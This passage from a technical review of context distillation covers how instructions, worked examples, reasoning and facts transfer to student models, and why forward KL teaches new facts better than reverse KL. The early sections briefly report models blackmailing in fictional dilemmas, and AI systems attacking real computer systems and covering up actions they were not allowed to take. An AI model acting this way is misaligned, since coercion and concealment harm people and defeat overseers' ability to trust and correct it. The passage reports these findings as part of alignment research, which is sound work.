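| Near-copies, answered with extra ethical instructions | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more conversations | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

On the test, training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test. But training on these near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations, and the model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on similar near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

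Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), another researcher at Anthropic, gave a less hopeful assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The two accounts are compatible, because the earlier results show that some training carries over to quite different situations, but not that it usually does. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on older models, had no systematic evidence on how well their methods work as models become more capable, and warned that their tests could miss some kinds of misbehaviour.

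### What a description leaves for the model to do

The second kind of near-copy in the table is a form of context distillation. The researchers had Claude answer with extra instructions in the system prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and strongly opposed to deception, then removed the instructions before training. Both sets of near-copies contained only conversations in which Claude behaved well, but the answers written with the instructions more often discussed ethical reasons. That difference cut misbehaviour from 15% to 3%.

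Claude wrote the advice by a similar procedure with one more step. It answered each question under an instruction to follow the constitution, then rewrote the answer with the relevant section of the constitution in its prompt. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly lower than with no training. Distillation produced both the near-copies, which failed to carry over to the audits, and the advice, which did carry over. So answering with the right context isn't enough to make a behaviour general, and the choice of training questions seems to matter just as much.

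To act on a description it saw in training, a model has to recall it without a reminder, recognise that it applies, work out what it requires in the case at hand and do it. When a developer distils the instruction instead, the teacher completes these steps for every training question. Ordinary fine-tuning on "Pangolin answers in German" changes how the model predicts the words in that sentence, while distillation trains it to start its answer to "What's the weather like?" in German. With the library's rule, the teacher's answers would also show the student who pays and who is exempt.

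A description can cover cases that no training question includes. The library's rule determines the fine for every combination of borrower and reservation, whereas a distilled student may have seen only some of them. This may be why combining descriptions with demonstrations works well in several of these experiments. Demonstrations from other chatbots roughly doubled the effect of GPT-3's paraphrased descriptions, and models that learned business rules completed more tasks when trained on both policy text and worked solutions than on solutions alone. Kutasov and colleagues also had the impression that teaching principles and demonstrating good behaviour worked best together.

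Answers written by a teacher can also pass on habits that nobody intended. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that was confused about the date and used blackmail in a fictional dilemma. They traced both faults largely to the model that had written its training answers. Filtering out bad examples often worked poorly. For some small sets of questions, having a different model write the answers removed the faults, but deleting the questions did not. Context distillation should be less prone to this problem when the teacher and student start as the same model, because the student already has most of the teacher's habits and the rest come from the context.

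## Do worked examples and step-by-step reasoning survive?

A distilled model can keep most of the benefit of worked examples and written reasoning on problems like those it trained on, but the benefit often shrinks on harder or unfamiliar problems. Training a model to match a copy of itself that has seen the solution can even make it reason worse. In several experiments from 2026, students did as well when their teachers saw the wrong solution as when they saw the right one, so a higher score after distillation may have little to do with what the context contained.

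### Learning from worked examples

Suppose someone wants a model to turn English questions into database queries and has a few questions paired with correct queries. They can put these pairs in the prompt, train the model on them directly, or distil a prompt that contains them.

Snell and colleagues compared the three options in 2022 on SPIDER, a collection of databases with questions and matching queries. The teacher, a code model with 6.7 billion weights, had four or eight solved questions about a database in its prompt. The student saw only the layout of the database and a new question. The percentages of exactly matching queries were:

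| | Four examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, no examples | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Trained directly on the examples | 13.4 | 18.9 |
| Distilled | 22.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples in the prompt | 27.7 | 28.2 |

The distilled student's retained share is 80% with four examples and 99% with eight, compared with 48% and 67% for direct training. Part of distillation's lead of about nine points probably comes from extra training data. The model wrote more questions in the style of the examples and the teacher answered them, whereas direct training used only the original pairs. Some of the gain for both methods must also come from learning the output format, since a model that scores 0.3% has barely learned what kind of output to produce.

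Distillation can also use more examples than fit in a prompt. For four databases with very long layouts, only four examples fit in the prompt. The researchers kept four in the student's prompt and showed the teacher different sets of four drawn from eight. The student's score rose from 14.2% to 16.2%, a small gain given margins of error of 0.8 and 0.6 points.

A later comparison is much less informative. In *Efficient LLM Context Distillation*, Upadhayaya, Smith and colleagues (2024) distilled prompts with 16 examples into four models from Meta's older OPT family, ranging from 125 million to 2.7 billion weights. The tasks were yes-or-no questions about whether one sentence follows from another or paraphrases it. Each student trained on 32 unlabelled questions. The researchers took the results for prompting and few-shot fine-tuning (direct training on a few examples) from an earlier paper.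 They concluded that distillation matched prompting on familiar data, beat it on unfamiliar data and fell short of fine-tuning.

Their scores are too close to chance to support that ranking. Averaged over the models and tasks, the teachers answered 52.0% of the questions correctly, and the students answered 52.0% correctly on familiar data and 51.6% on unfamiliar data. The highest student score, 71% for the smallest model on unfamiliar paraphrase data, could come from a model that nearly always answers "no", if most of the pairs are not paraphrases. These teachers had learned very little from their examples, so the students had little to retain.

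### From written steps to direct answers

When a model writes out its reasoning, each step becomes context for the steps after it. To add 58 and 67, it might write "8 + 7 = 15, write 5, carry 1; 5 + 6 + 1 = 12" and then give the answer, 125.

Snell and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to add without writing out the steps. They fine-tuned the language model T5-small on 500 worked sums. It could then add numbers of up to eight digits with 93% accuracy when it wrote out the steps. A program deleted the steps from this teacher model's output, and the student trained to give the final answer immediately. The student's accuracy without written steps rose from 0% to 94.7%. Two other ways of using the worked sums did worse. Training on the steps first and then on bare answers reached 72%, and training on both together reached 61%.

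The student trained on sums with mostly correct answers, without seeing the teacher's steps. The teacher's reasoning mattered because it made those answers correct. A calculator could also have supplied correct answers, so the result doesn't show that the student adds in the same way as the teacher.

The researchers then distilled addition into TK-Instruct, the larger model from their instruction experiments. Its accuracy at answering eight-digit sums directly rose from 1% to 17%, and its accuracy on short word problems, such as how many turkeys two people have altogether, rose from 17% to 30%. The model had therefore learned something it could use outside the format of the training sums, although it still got most word problems wrong. Its general ability to follow instructions did not decline, probably because the training data also included over 65,000 ordinary instruction examples.

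### Do hidden layers repeat the written steps?

A model that has stopped writing its steps might still perform them internally, one layer after another, or it might have found a different method. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning through Internalization*, using tasks simple enough to distinguish the two.

In one task, the model starts with a number, adds a series of others, and after each addition keeps only the remainder on division by 7. If it starts with 3 and adds 5, 6 and 2, the written steps are 1, 0 and 2. A model could compute one step per layer, or it could add all the numbers at once to get 16 and take the remainder once, which also gives 2.

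Small transformers failed to learn some multi-step tasks from final answers alone but learned them easily when the training text included every step. The researchers then removed the steps from the training text a few at a time, and many of the models learned to answer immediately. Like context distillation, this training can replace written steps with a direct answer, but it is a different method because a program supplied the correct answers.

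The successful models seem to have learned shortcuts that process many numbers in parallel. They can't have been performing one step per layer, because most had four layers and handled up to 25 steps, and some succeeded with a single layer. With the number of weights held roughly constant, making the models wider helped more than making them deeper, and 25-layer models did poorly.

These shortcuts were less reliable on series whose totals were skewed compared with those in training. Models that wrote their steps were hardly affected, but those that answered directly often failed, and accuracy fell further as more steps were removed from training. The spread of training totals may explain this. The total of 25 random numbers from 0 to 6 averages 75, with a standard deviation of 10, so about 95% of the training totals lie between 55 and 95, although totals up to 150 are possible. A model that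 writes each step never has to find the remainder of a number above 12, whereas one that adds everything first needs the right remainder for totals that almost never appeared in training.

How easily a model can drop the steps also depends on the task. Remainders on division by 11 or 13 were harder to internalise than remainders on division by 14, 15 or 16. The researchers suggest this is because 11 and 13 are prime. To find a remainder on division by 15, a model can work out the remainders for 3 and 5 in parallel and combine them, but 11 can't be split this way. They proved that a transformer can use such splits to solve the task with fewer weights, but they did not prove that this explains the training results.

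They also proved that training on written steps can help a model find a method that doesn't need them. The model receives a string of ones and zeros and has to say whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd. Researchers believe that learning this from answers alone is computationally hard when there are many hidden positions. If the digits in those positions are 1, 0 and 1, the written steps give the running result after each digit, which is odd, odd, even. The model trains on these steps, which are then removed. The final model adds the relevant digits, gets 2 and answers "even". The proof guarantees correct answers on every input, but for a model with the odd-or-even function built in. In their experiments, the models had to learn that part.

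Larger language models show a similar dependence on the task. *Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-4B, which writes a long draft with checks and false starts before its answer when its thinking mode is on. The teacher had thinking on and some or all of a draft already in its prompt, while the student had thinking off and no draft.

On school mathematics problems, the untrained student scored 86% and the teacher 94%. After distillation with the whole draft hidden from it, the student scored about 92%, retaining 75% of the teacher's lead, and wrote an eighth as much text as the teacher. On graph colouring, where the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match, the same training lowered the student's score from 29% to 12%. Students trained with only 30 to 70% of the draft hidden scored 96 to 98% on this task, above the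 teacher's 92%, and wrote considerably less than the teacher.

The researchers conclude that a model can't fully internalise graph colouring, but their own comparison suggests a narrower conclusion, because a student trained off-policy on bare solutions did learn to colour one kind of graph directly. It got 88.7% of the familiar graphs right, writing only about 70 tokens for each. Like the small transformers, it did poorly on unfamiliar problems. It scored 11.4% on harder graphs that need six colours, and on school mathematics it wrote until it reached the length limit and got nothing right.

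### A teacher that has seen the solution

Much of the work in 2026 put the correct solution to a problem in the teacher's prompt and trained the student on-policy. This self-distillation gives the student detailed guidance at every step without a larger teacher. However, the student still has to search for the solution, which the teacher doesn't need to do because its prompt contains it.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how seeing the solution changes a model's writing. They gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model a hundred mathematics problems that it usually got wrong, and counted words that express uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

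| In the prompt, besides the problem | Correct | Tokens per answer | Uncertainty words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution without its draft | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including its draft | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers, written either without help or with the full solution in view. Training on the unaided answers changed accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition only a little, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on answers written with the solution in view lowered it to 20.2%. The model had learned from these answers to write as if it already knew where the argument was going.

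On-policy training did similar damage. The same model lost about 40% on AIME 2024 when its teacher had full solutions, and less when the teacher had solutions without drafts. To test whether the loss of uncertainty words was a cause, the researchers added a penalty for ten such words to ordinary reinforcement learning. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation. This supports a role for expressed uncertainty in general, but it doesn't show how much the words themselves matter, because the penalty may also have removed useful checks that begin with "wait".

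In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five thinking models on mathematics solutions, and all five became less accurate. The smallest model's average accuracy on three competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative drop of 17%. The smallest drop among the five was from 61.2% to 60.4%.

Their controls suggest that giving the teacher the solution caused the drop in accuracy. Accuracy rose to 39.2% when a larger model taught the smallest one without the solution, but fell to 35.0% when the same teacher was given the solution. Both students trained on answers cut off at 4,096 tokens, so short training answers alone can't explain the drop. Giving the self-teacher only the final answer also did less harm than giving it the whole solution.

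The harm appeared mainly at high token limits. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before or better, because they reached an answer sooner. With 32,000 or more, the original models matched or outperformed them. Kaur and colleagues looked for "forks", places where the teacher gives no next token a probability of 25% or more, so several lines of argument remain open. In one thinking model, showing the teacher the full solution reduced the typical share of forks from about 8.3% of positions to 3.5%. The teacher also discouraged words used to start reconsidering a step, which the student needs when it has made a mistake and has no solution to consult.

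A less detailed hint may therefore teach more than a complete solution, but no single level of detail seems best. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared full solutions with the answer alone, a named strategy, a general way of framing the problem, and the problem's category. The best choice depended on the task and the size of the student.

### Why some studies find gains

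Several earlier studies reported that self-distillation beat reinforcement learning. One reason for the disagreement is the choice of test problems. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) re-examined a coding result in which the training and test problems were the same and only some of the checks on the programs were new. They repeated the training on half of the problems and tested on the other half. The table gives the change in the percentage of problems solved.

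| Model | Self-distillation: trained problems, new checks | Self-distillation: new problems | Reinforcement learning: new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

In science, self-distillation improved accuracy on the subject the model had practised, but training on any of four sciences lowered average accuracy in the other areas tested by 7 to 17 points. The chemistry questions came in only six main types, and the test used the same types. Kim and colleagues suggest that this explains the improvement within a subject, because a short, confident routine is enough for such questions, while varied competition problems require more searching.

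Another difference is whether the student trains with thinking on. Three of the studies tested Qwen3-8B on the same three competitions, so their results can be compared fairly directly. The scores are average percentages of correct answers. Thinking was on during the test for the first row and off for the others.

| Study | Student in training | Teacher | Before | Teacher saw the solution | Teacher saw another problem's solution | Teacher saw no solution |
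|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues | Thinking | Thinking | 63.5 | 57.8 | – | – |
| Adhinarta and colleagues | Not thinking | Thinking | 19.3 | 33.1 | 33.2 | 44.6 |
| Adhinarta and colleagues | Not thinking | Not thinking | 19.3 | 19.5 | 19.1 | 20.4 |
| Ichihara and colleagues | Not thinking | Not thinking | 20.4 | 31.1 | 41.4 | – |

The last row comes from *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026). In the second row, the gain comes from the teacher's thinking mode. The students began to write out their reasoning even though thinking was off, and some wrote the marker that closes a thinking section without having opened one. Their answers became several times longer. This habit transferred best when the teacher was not given a solution.

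The last two rows conflict. With thinking off in both models, Adhinarta and colleagues found no benefit and Ichihara and colleagues found a large one. Ichihara and colleagues trained only once per condition, but chance probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because Hao and colleagues also found a clear gain on the same model with a similar method and three runs. Details of the training must matter, but nobody has identified which ones.

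Even the largest gain in the table, from 20% to 41% with thinking off, doesn't require new mathematical ability. Before this training, Qwen3-8B scored about 63% on these competitions with thinking on, so it may only be using more of the ability it already had.

### The wrong solution works too

In the last row of the table, a solution to a different problem produced a better student than the solution to the problem at hand, even though the teacher's prompt warned that it was not a hint. Ichihara and colleagues then varied the teacher's context further for Qwen3-4B, with thinking off throughout. These are the students' average scores on the same competitions:

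| Teacher's additional context | Score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 18.7 |
| Solution to the problem itself | 23.1 |
| Final answer to the problem itself | 15.3 |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 26.1 |
| One algebra solution, the same every time | 28.5 |
| The same algebra solution with an error in it | 29.6 |
| The sum 1 + 1, worked out | 4.3 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9 |

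A single flawed solution to an unrelated problem worked at least as well as any other context. The context still mattered, since the trivial sum and the physics solutions made the student worse. A substantial piece of mathematics in the prompt apparently changes how the teacher continues any mathematical argument, such as how it lays out steps and when it stops, and the student learns to do the same.

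In Hao and colleagues' controls, wrong solutions and an instruction to reason briefly also raised scores, which supports the same conclusion. An instruction to commit to one approach without backtracking raised scores by 16.9 points, almost as much as the instruction to reason briefly, while an instruction to question every step raised them by only 1.7.

The two successful instructions made the teacher's predictions much more certain, so the researchers suggest that students may improve by becoming more decisive. That can't be the full explanation, because correct solutions helped too and hardly changed the teacher's certainty. The explanation also seems to conflict with the finding that confident reasoning is harmful. The two results may apply to different models, since a thinking model depends on reconsidering its steps, while a model with thinking off may use too much of its shorter answer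 hesitating.

A higher score therefore doesn't prove that the student learned the content of its teacher's context, because the teacher's style alone may have raised the score. Subtracting the score of a student whose teacher saw an irrelevant solution corrects for this. Ichihara and colleagues' Qwen3-8B gained almost 11 points, reaching 31.1, when its teacher saw correct solutions, but it scored 41.4 when the teacher saw irrelevant ones, so the corrected difference is about −10 points.

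The student may still have learned something from the solutions. A solution to one competition problem rarely helps with another, so the test could easily miss what the student remembered. A better test would use the training problems, or new problems that need the same unusual method, and compare students whose teachers saw the right solutions with students whose teachers saw the wrong ones.

### Problems the student could not solve before

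Hao and colleagues' experiment on initial accuracy comes closer to such a test, because it retested the student on the training problems. On problems the untrained student never solved, off-policy distillation helped far more than on-policy distillation, and longer training didn't close the gap.

The likely reason, again, is that on-policy training gives feedback only on what the student writes. In a separate test with invented facts, longer answers also took longer to learn on-policy. The same limit could also explain why Kalwar and colleagues' student learned to colour graphs directly from written solutions but not from feedback on its own attempts.

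Off-policy distillation also helped on a hundred other problems that the student had never solved or trained on. The student can't have learned their solutions from its teacher's context, so at least part of the improvement was general. Only the additional gain on the trained problems could come from memorizing particular solutions.

Hao and colleagues combined the two methods in what they call localized context distillation. The student writes an attempt, and the model, with feedback such as a correct solution, finds the passage where the attempt went wrong and writes a hint for it. The teacher rewrites only that passage, continuing from the student's own text, and the student trains on the rewritten part. The average scores for Qwen3-8B were:

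| Method | Eight mathematics tests | Coding tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.8 | 13.0 |
| On-policy, solutions to other problems | 42.3 | 13.0 |
| On-policy, relevant context | 42.4 | 13.7 |
| Off-policy, relevant context | 41.1 | 14.6 |
| Localized | 48.0 | 17.2 |

In mathematics, irrelevant solutions again worked as well as relevant context when the training was on-policy. In coding, they gave no gain, which makes it more likely that the localized method's four-point gain there comes from the content of the hints. Choosing the passage at random, or giving the teacher the whole record of the attempt instead of a specific hint, also lowered the scores. The researchers don't report the direct control, which would be to rewrite the same passages with hints meant for other problems.

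## Why do skills transfer more easily than new facts?

The choice of training loss explains much of the difference. On-policy training usually minimises reverse KL, which does little to raise the probability of tokens the student is very unlikely to produce. New names and numbers often consist of such tokens, whereas the steps of a new skill are often ones the student might have written anyway. Using forward KL instead restores much of the transfer of facts, but a student trained only on its own text can still learn them slowly.

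### Random tables and branching trees

Ordinary questions rarely separate knowledge from reasoning, because a wrong answer can come from a missing fact or a faulty reasoning step. Tang and Yang separated the two with invented arithmetic. Each fact is a table that assigns a random digit to every pair of digits. To combine 1234 with 5678, the model looks up the pairs 1 and 5, 2 and 6, 3 and 7, and 4 and 8, and writes down the four results, such as 9025. The table isn't in the prompt and no rule links its hundred entries, so the model must have memorised them to answer correctly.

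The skill is doing several of these calculations in the right order. Writing ∘ for a calculation with a table, compare

$$((a\circ b)\circ c)\circ d \qquad\text{and}\qquad (a\circ b)\circ(c\circ d).$$

The first is a chain, in which each step uses the previous result. The second is a branching tree, in which the model has to work out a ∘ b, set that result aside while it works out c ∘ d, and then combine the two. Each multi-step test problem had seven calculations, and the models wrote out every step.

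The student first learned twenty tables and practised chains. It then solved at most 1.8% of the trees in the main test, and almost no calculations with five further tables. Tang and Yang trained three copies of it as teachers. One learned the five tables, one learned to solve trees using the original twenty, and one learned both. Each then taught a fresh copy of the student on-policy, with reverse KL. In a control, an unchanged copy of the student acted as the teacher. These are the averages for four models with 0.6 to 7 billion weights:

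| What the teacher had learned | Test | Student | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | Trees of unseen shapes | 79.10% | 0.72% |
| Five new tables | One calculation with a new table | 13.12% | 0.03% |
| Five new tables | Seven-step chain using only new tables | 0.54% | – |

Neither the teachers nor the students had practised on trees of these shapes, so the students had learned a general procedure. Giving students 32 attempts at each question raised their score on single calculations with the new tables only to 15.74%. Students of the teacher with both abilities learned the trees but not the tables, although they practised both in the same training run. Going by the mix of training problems, each entry in the new tables came up roughly 1,300 times, so a lack of practice doesn't explain the failure either.

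In its written steps for a chain with new tables, one student passed every result correctly to the next step but got most of the lookups wrong. For example, it wrote 0135 where the table gives 8135.

Tang and Yang then varied the loss and the source of the training text separately. These are the scores on single calculations with new tables:

| Model | Student's text, reverse KL | Student's text, forward KL | Teacher's text, forward KL |
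|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.95% | 54.10% | 54.05% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32.95% | 94.10% | 93.00% |

For new facts, changing the loss made a large difference, and changing who wrote the text made almost none. For the skill, the loss made little difference in Qwen, which solved 76.8% of the unseen trees after training on its own text with reverse KL and 76.4% with forward KL. The source of the text mattered more. Training on the student's own text made correct solutions more probable in both models and with both losses, and it raised accuracy in three of the four comparisons.

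The ToDi loss, which mixes forward and reverse KL separately for each token in the vocabulary, scored highest on both tests with Qwen, at 64.3% on the tables and 86.4% on the trees. Two other mixtures scored below 14% on the tables, so adding some forward KL isn't always enough.

Tang and Yang found a similar split on real questions. They trained one teacher on 809 questions about events of 2026 and distilled it on those same questions. The teacher scored 84.55%, but the student's score fell from 11.25% to 9.64%. A second teacher, trained on competition mathematics, raised its student's score from 17.41% to 23.88% on 201 new problems. That gain was only 13 problems, about a quarter of the teacher's lead, and the facts teacher's student also gained four on the same mathematics problems. The results are therefore clearer evidence that distillation failed to pass on facts than that it passed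 on a skill.

The two kinds of training also changed different parts of Qwen3-4B. Learning tables mainly changed the last layers, and learning trees mainly changed the early and middle ones. The cosine similarity between the two sets of changes was close to zero, which Tang and Yang take as a sign that facts and skills use separate directions in the weights. But almost any two unrelated changes to millions of weights would have a similarity near zero, so this is weak evidence for their claim.

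None of these teachers was given a context. Their facts and skills were already in their weights, so the experiment is relevant to context distillation only because both use the same losses.

### Why reverse KL neglects unlikely tokens

At each position in a text, a model computes a score *z* for every token and turns the scores into probabilities. Write *q* for the student's probabilities and *p* for the teacher's, as before. For a token *a*,

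$$q_a=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}, \qquad \frac{\partial q_b}{\partial z_a}=q_b\big(\mathbf{1}[a=b]-q_a\big).$$

Under the second formula, raising one token's score raises that token's probability and lowers the probabilities of all the others. Training changes each score according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the score rises. If the gradient is negative, a higher score would reduce the loss, so training raises the score.

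The student's probabilities enter forward KL only through the term −Σ p_b ln q_b. Its gradient is therefore

$$-\sum_b p_b\big(\mathbf{1}[a=b]-q_a\big)=q_a-p_a.$$

For reverse KL, R = Σ q_b ln(q_b / p_b), the same rule gives

$$\sum_b q_b\big(\mathbf{1}[a=b]-q_a\big)\Big(\ln\frac{q_b}{p_b}+1\Big)=q_a\Big(\ln\frac{q_a}{p_a}-R\Big).$$

*OPSRD* (2026) compares the two gradients, and *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (Cho, Jeon and Choo) derives the second. The student's probability for the token, q_a, multiplies the whole second gradient. As q_a shrinks, the logarithm grows, but far too slowly to keep the gradient from shrinking too.

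Suppose the teacher has read a document and gives the right token a probability of 0.9, while the student gives it 0.0001. Suppose also that both models divide the remaining probability among the other tokens in the same proportions. Then R is about 2.30, and the gradients are

$$0.0001-0.9\approx-0.90 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.0001\times(-9.10-2.30)\approx-0.00114.$$

The gradient under reverse KL is about 790 times smaller. The next table repeats the calculation for other starting points, with the teacher always at 0.9 and the minus signs left out.

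| Student's probability | Example | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Forward divided by reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | A token in a random code | 0.900 | 0.0011 | 790 |
| 0.001 | "Mara", when asked who keeps Skerry Point | 0.899 | 0.0091 | 99 |
| 0.1 | One of ten digits | 0.800 | 0.396 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | "Yes", when asked if Skerry Point is red | 0.700 | 0.573 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | A step the student takes half the time | 0.400 | 0.549 | 0.7 |

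Reverse KL works well for strengthening something the student already does half the time, but poorly for teaching it an unexpected name. Likewise, a deduction with a yes-or-no conclusion should transfer well under either loss, while one whose conclusion names an unfamiliar person should transfer much better under forward KL.

This may also explain why trees transferred even though the students had solved so few of them. A solution needs several correct choices in a row, so a student that made the right choice half the time at each of six steps would solve only 1.6% of the trees. Reverse KL would still give it a strong signal at every step. The students' first training had included lists of separate calculations, so they had already been trained to start a new one. Tang and Yang do not report the probabilities of the individual choices, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

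The gradient argument is about how fast a student learns, since both losses have the same optimum and the student could in principle reach it with either. The ratio of 790 doesn't measure how much longer training takes, because the gradient grows as the student learns. Common training algorithms also rescale each weight's updates according to the recent size of its gradients, but this helps little if larger gradients from other tokens outweigh the one that carries the fact.

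The argument explains Tang and Yang's own result on tables less well. They describe the student as spreading its probability over candidates it can't tell apart. If it gave each of the ten digits 10%, reverse KL would have started with about half the gradient of forward KL, which seems too small a difference to explain a fall from 54% to 11%. Perhaps reverse KL makes the student settle early on a few digits, so the others also become unlikely tokens, but this is only a guess.

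Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Their teacher has the correct answer in its prompt, and teacher and student both predict the tokens of that answer, so the text is identical under the two losses. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on recent news and on tool use, where the model reads the instructions for a piece of software and writes a correct request to it.

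| Task | Before training | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts from the news | 1.50% | 38.00% | 11.00% |
| Tool use | 34.02% | 66.30% | 55.67% |

Reverse KL achieved 67% of forward KL's gain on tool use, where the model already had some ability, but only 26% on the news.

### Random codes

Cho, Jeon and Choo tested the same idea with a teacher that is given a document listing 64 names, each with a random code, in sentences of the form "The code for this name is that code." The student is given only the question, and it can't infer the codes because they are random. Cho and colleagues varied the number of symbols in the alphabet from 2 to 62 and the length of the codes from 2 to 128 characters. For each kind of code, they trained Qwen3-1.7B for 400 steps with each of the four combinations of loss and text source.

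Students trained with forward KL learned faster than those trained with reverse KL in every case, regardless of who wrote the text. On the easiest codes in the main comparison, which had eight digits, both forward-KL students reached their best score within 100 steps, while both reverse-KL students were still improving at step 400.

Larger alphabets made each symbol less likely and increasingly prevented reverse KL from working. With 32-character codes from an alphabet of 36 symbols, both students trained with reverse KL stalled, while both trained with forward KL recalled the codes as well as the teacher did with the list in its prompt. The untrained model gave these codes a total log-probability of −185 nats over 23 tokens, which works out at a typical probability of

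$$e^{-185/23}\approx 0.0003$$

for each correct token. At that level, reverse KL provides hardly any gradient.

### How one wrong symbol hides the rest

Length causes a separate problem for on-policy training. Suppose the code is ABCD and the student writes X first. The teacher can correct this symbol, since it gives A a high probability at the start. But the training program compares the two models' later predictions on text that starts with X, so the student gets no practice in writing B after A, C after AB or D after ABC.

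When the student trains on its own answers and initially gives the correct symbol a 10% probability at each position, it practises the second symbol after a correct beginning in one answer out of ten, the third in one out of a hundred and the fourth in one out of a thousand. It has to learn A before it gets much practice with B, and so on through the code. When the teacher writes the text, every answer contains A, AB and ABC, so the student practises all four positions at once.

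Cho and colleagues separated this effect from the effect of unlikely tokens by comparing the 23-token codes with 64-token codes that were about equally improbable as a whole, at 184 nats. Individual tokens in the longer codes were therefore more likely, with a typical probability of about 0.06. Even so, with forward KL, on-policy training collapsed on the longer codes while off-policy training still did well. When they made the 64-token codes more predictable, at 78 nats or a probability of about 0.3 per token, the on-policy student again came close to the teacher.

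Whether on-policy training works therefore doesn't depend on the number of tokens alone. In an ordinary 64-token sentence, a date and a surname may be the only parts the student couldn't have predicted, and it can write the rest without help. Hao and colleagues found that longer invented answers took longer to learn on-policy, which fits this account because those answers consisted entirely of made-up words.

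It also explains why the source of the text made no difference to Tang and Yang's tables. Each digit of an answer in those tables depends on two digits in the question, not on the answer digits before it, so a student model that gets the first digit wrong can still learn the second.

Skills can run into the same obstacle, and probably did on the mathematics problems that Hao and colleagues' student had never solved. The contrast between skills and facts therefore partly reflects whether the student sometimes produces the behaviour or almost never does.

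### Real documents

Random codes lack the structure of ordinary language, so Cho and colleagues repeated the comparison on real documents. They trained a separate student on each of twenty language-processing papers from QASPER and twenty biomedical articles from BioASQ. The teacher answered between 600 and 1,300 questions about each document with that document in its prompt. GPT-5.4 wrote about a hundred new questions per document for the test.

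The scores run from 0 to 1. The QASPER score is F1, which here measures the word overlap between the student's answer and the reference. For BioASQ, the student lists up to five answers and scores 1 if the first is correct, ½ if the first correct answer is in second place, and so on.

| Training | Llama 8B, QASPER | Llama 8B, BioASQ | Qwen3 8B, QASPER | Qwen3 8B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .148 | .151 | .157 | .151 |
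| On-policy, reverse KL | .390 | .324 | .302 | .276 |
| Off-policy, forward KL | .442 | .399 | .409 | .391 |
| Next-token training on the teacher's answers | .485 | .446 | .373 | .373 |
| Off-policy, forward KL, new answers at every step | .515 | .464 | .430 | .413 |
| Adaptive-policy distillation | .558 | .486 | .442 | .426 |
| None, with the document in the prompt | .764 | .748 | .701 | .713 |

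The usual on-policy method retained 22% to 39% of the document's benefit, less than even plain next-token training on the teacher's answers. Adaptive-policy distillation, Cho and colleagues' own method, retained 49% to 67%.

These shares are well below the 94% or more that Kujanpää and colleagues reached on questions about stated facts. One likely reason is that Kujanpää and colleagues generated thirty training questions for each test question, while Cho and colleagues generated only about ten. The results compare methods on a fixed budget and don't set an upper limit on what distillation can store.

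Adaptive-policy distillation intervenes where the teacher knows something that the student doesn't. At each position, a program measures the forward KL between the two models, *κ*, and converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

$$g=1-e^{-\kappa/\tau}$$

The next token comes from a mixture of the student and teacher, with weight *g* on the teacher. The loss likewise mixes forward and reverse KL, with weight *g* on forward KL. The setting τ, which was 0.3 for Llama, determines how easily *g* rises as the models diverge. On the question "Is Skerry Point red?", the student gave "yes" a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gave it 0.9. Forward KL was 1.15, so *g* was about 0.98 and the next token came almost entirely from the teacher. Where the models nearly agree, for example with a forward KL of 0.03, *g* is about 0.1 and training is close to ordinary on-policy distillation.

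To find out which part of the method matters, Cho and colleagues varied the text and the loss separately for Llama on BioASQ:

| Who writes the text | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Adaptive mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | .324 | .450 | .472 |
| Adaptive mixture of student and teacher | .309 | .479 | .486 |
| Teacher | .310 | .464 | .481 |

With reverse KL, having the teacher write the text didn't help. Switching the loss to forward KL, with the student still writing its own text, produced 78% of the full method's improvement over the usual recipe. Teacher-written text added a further, smaller gain only after that switch. The loss also mattered more than who wrote the text in the results for the codes.

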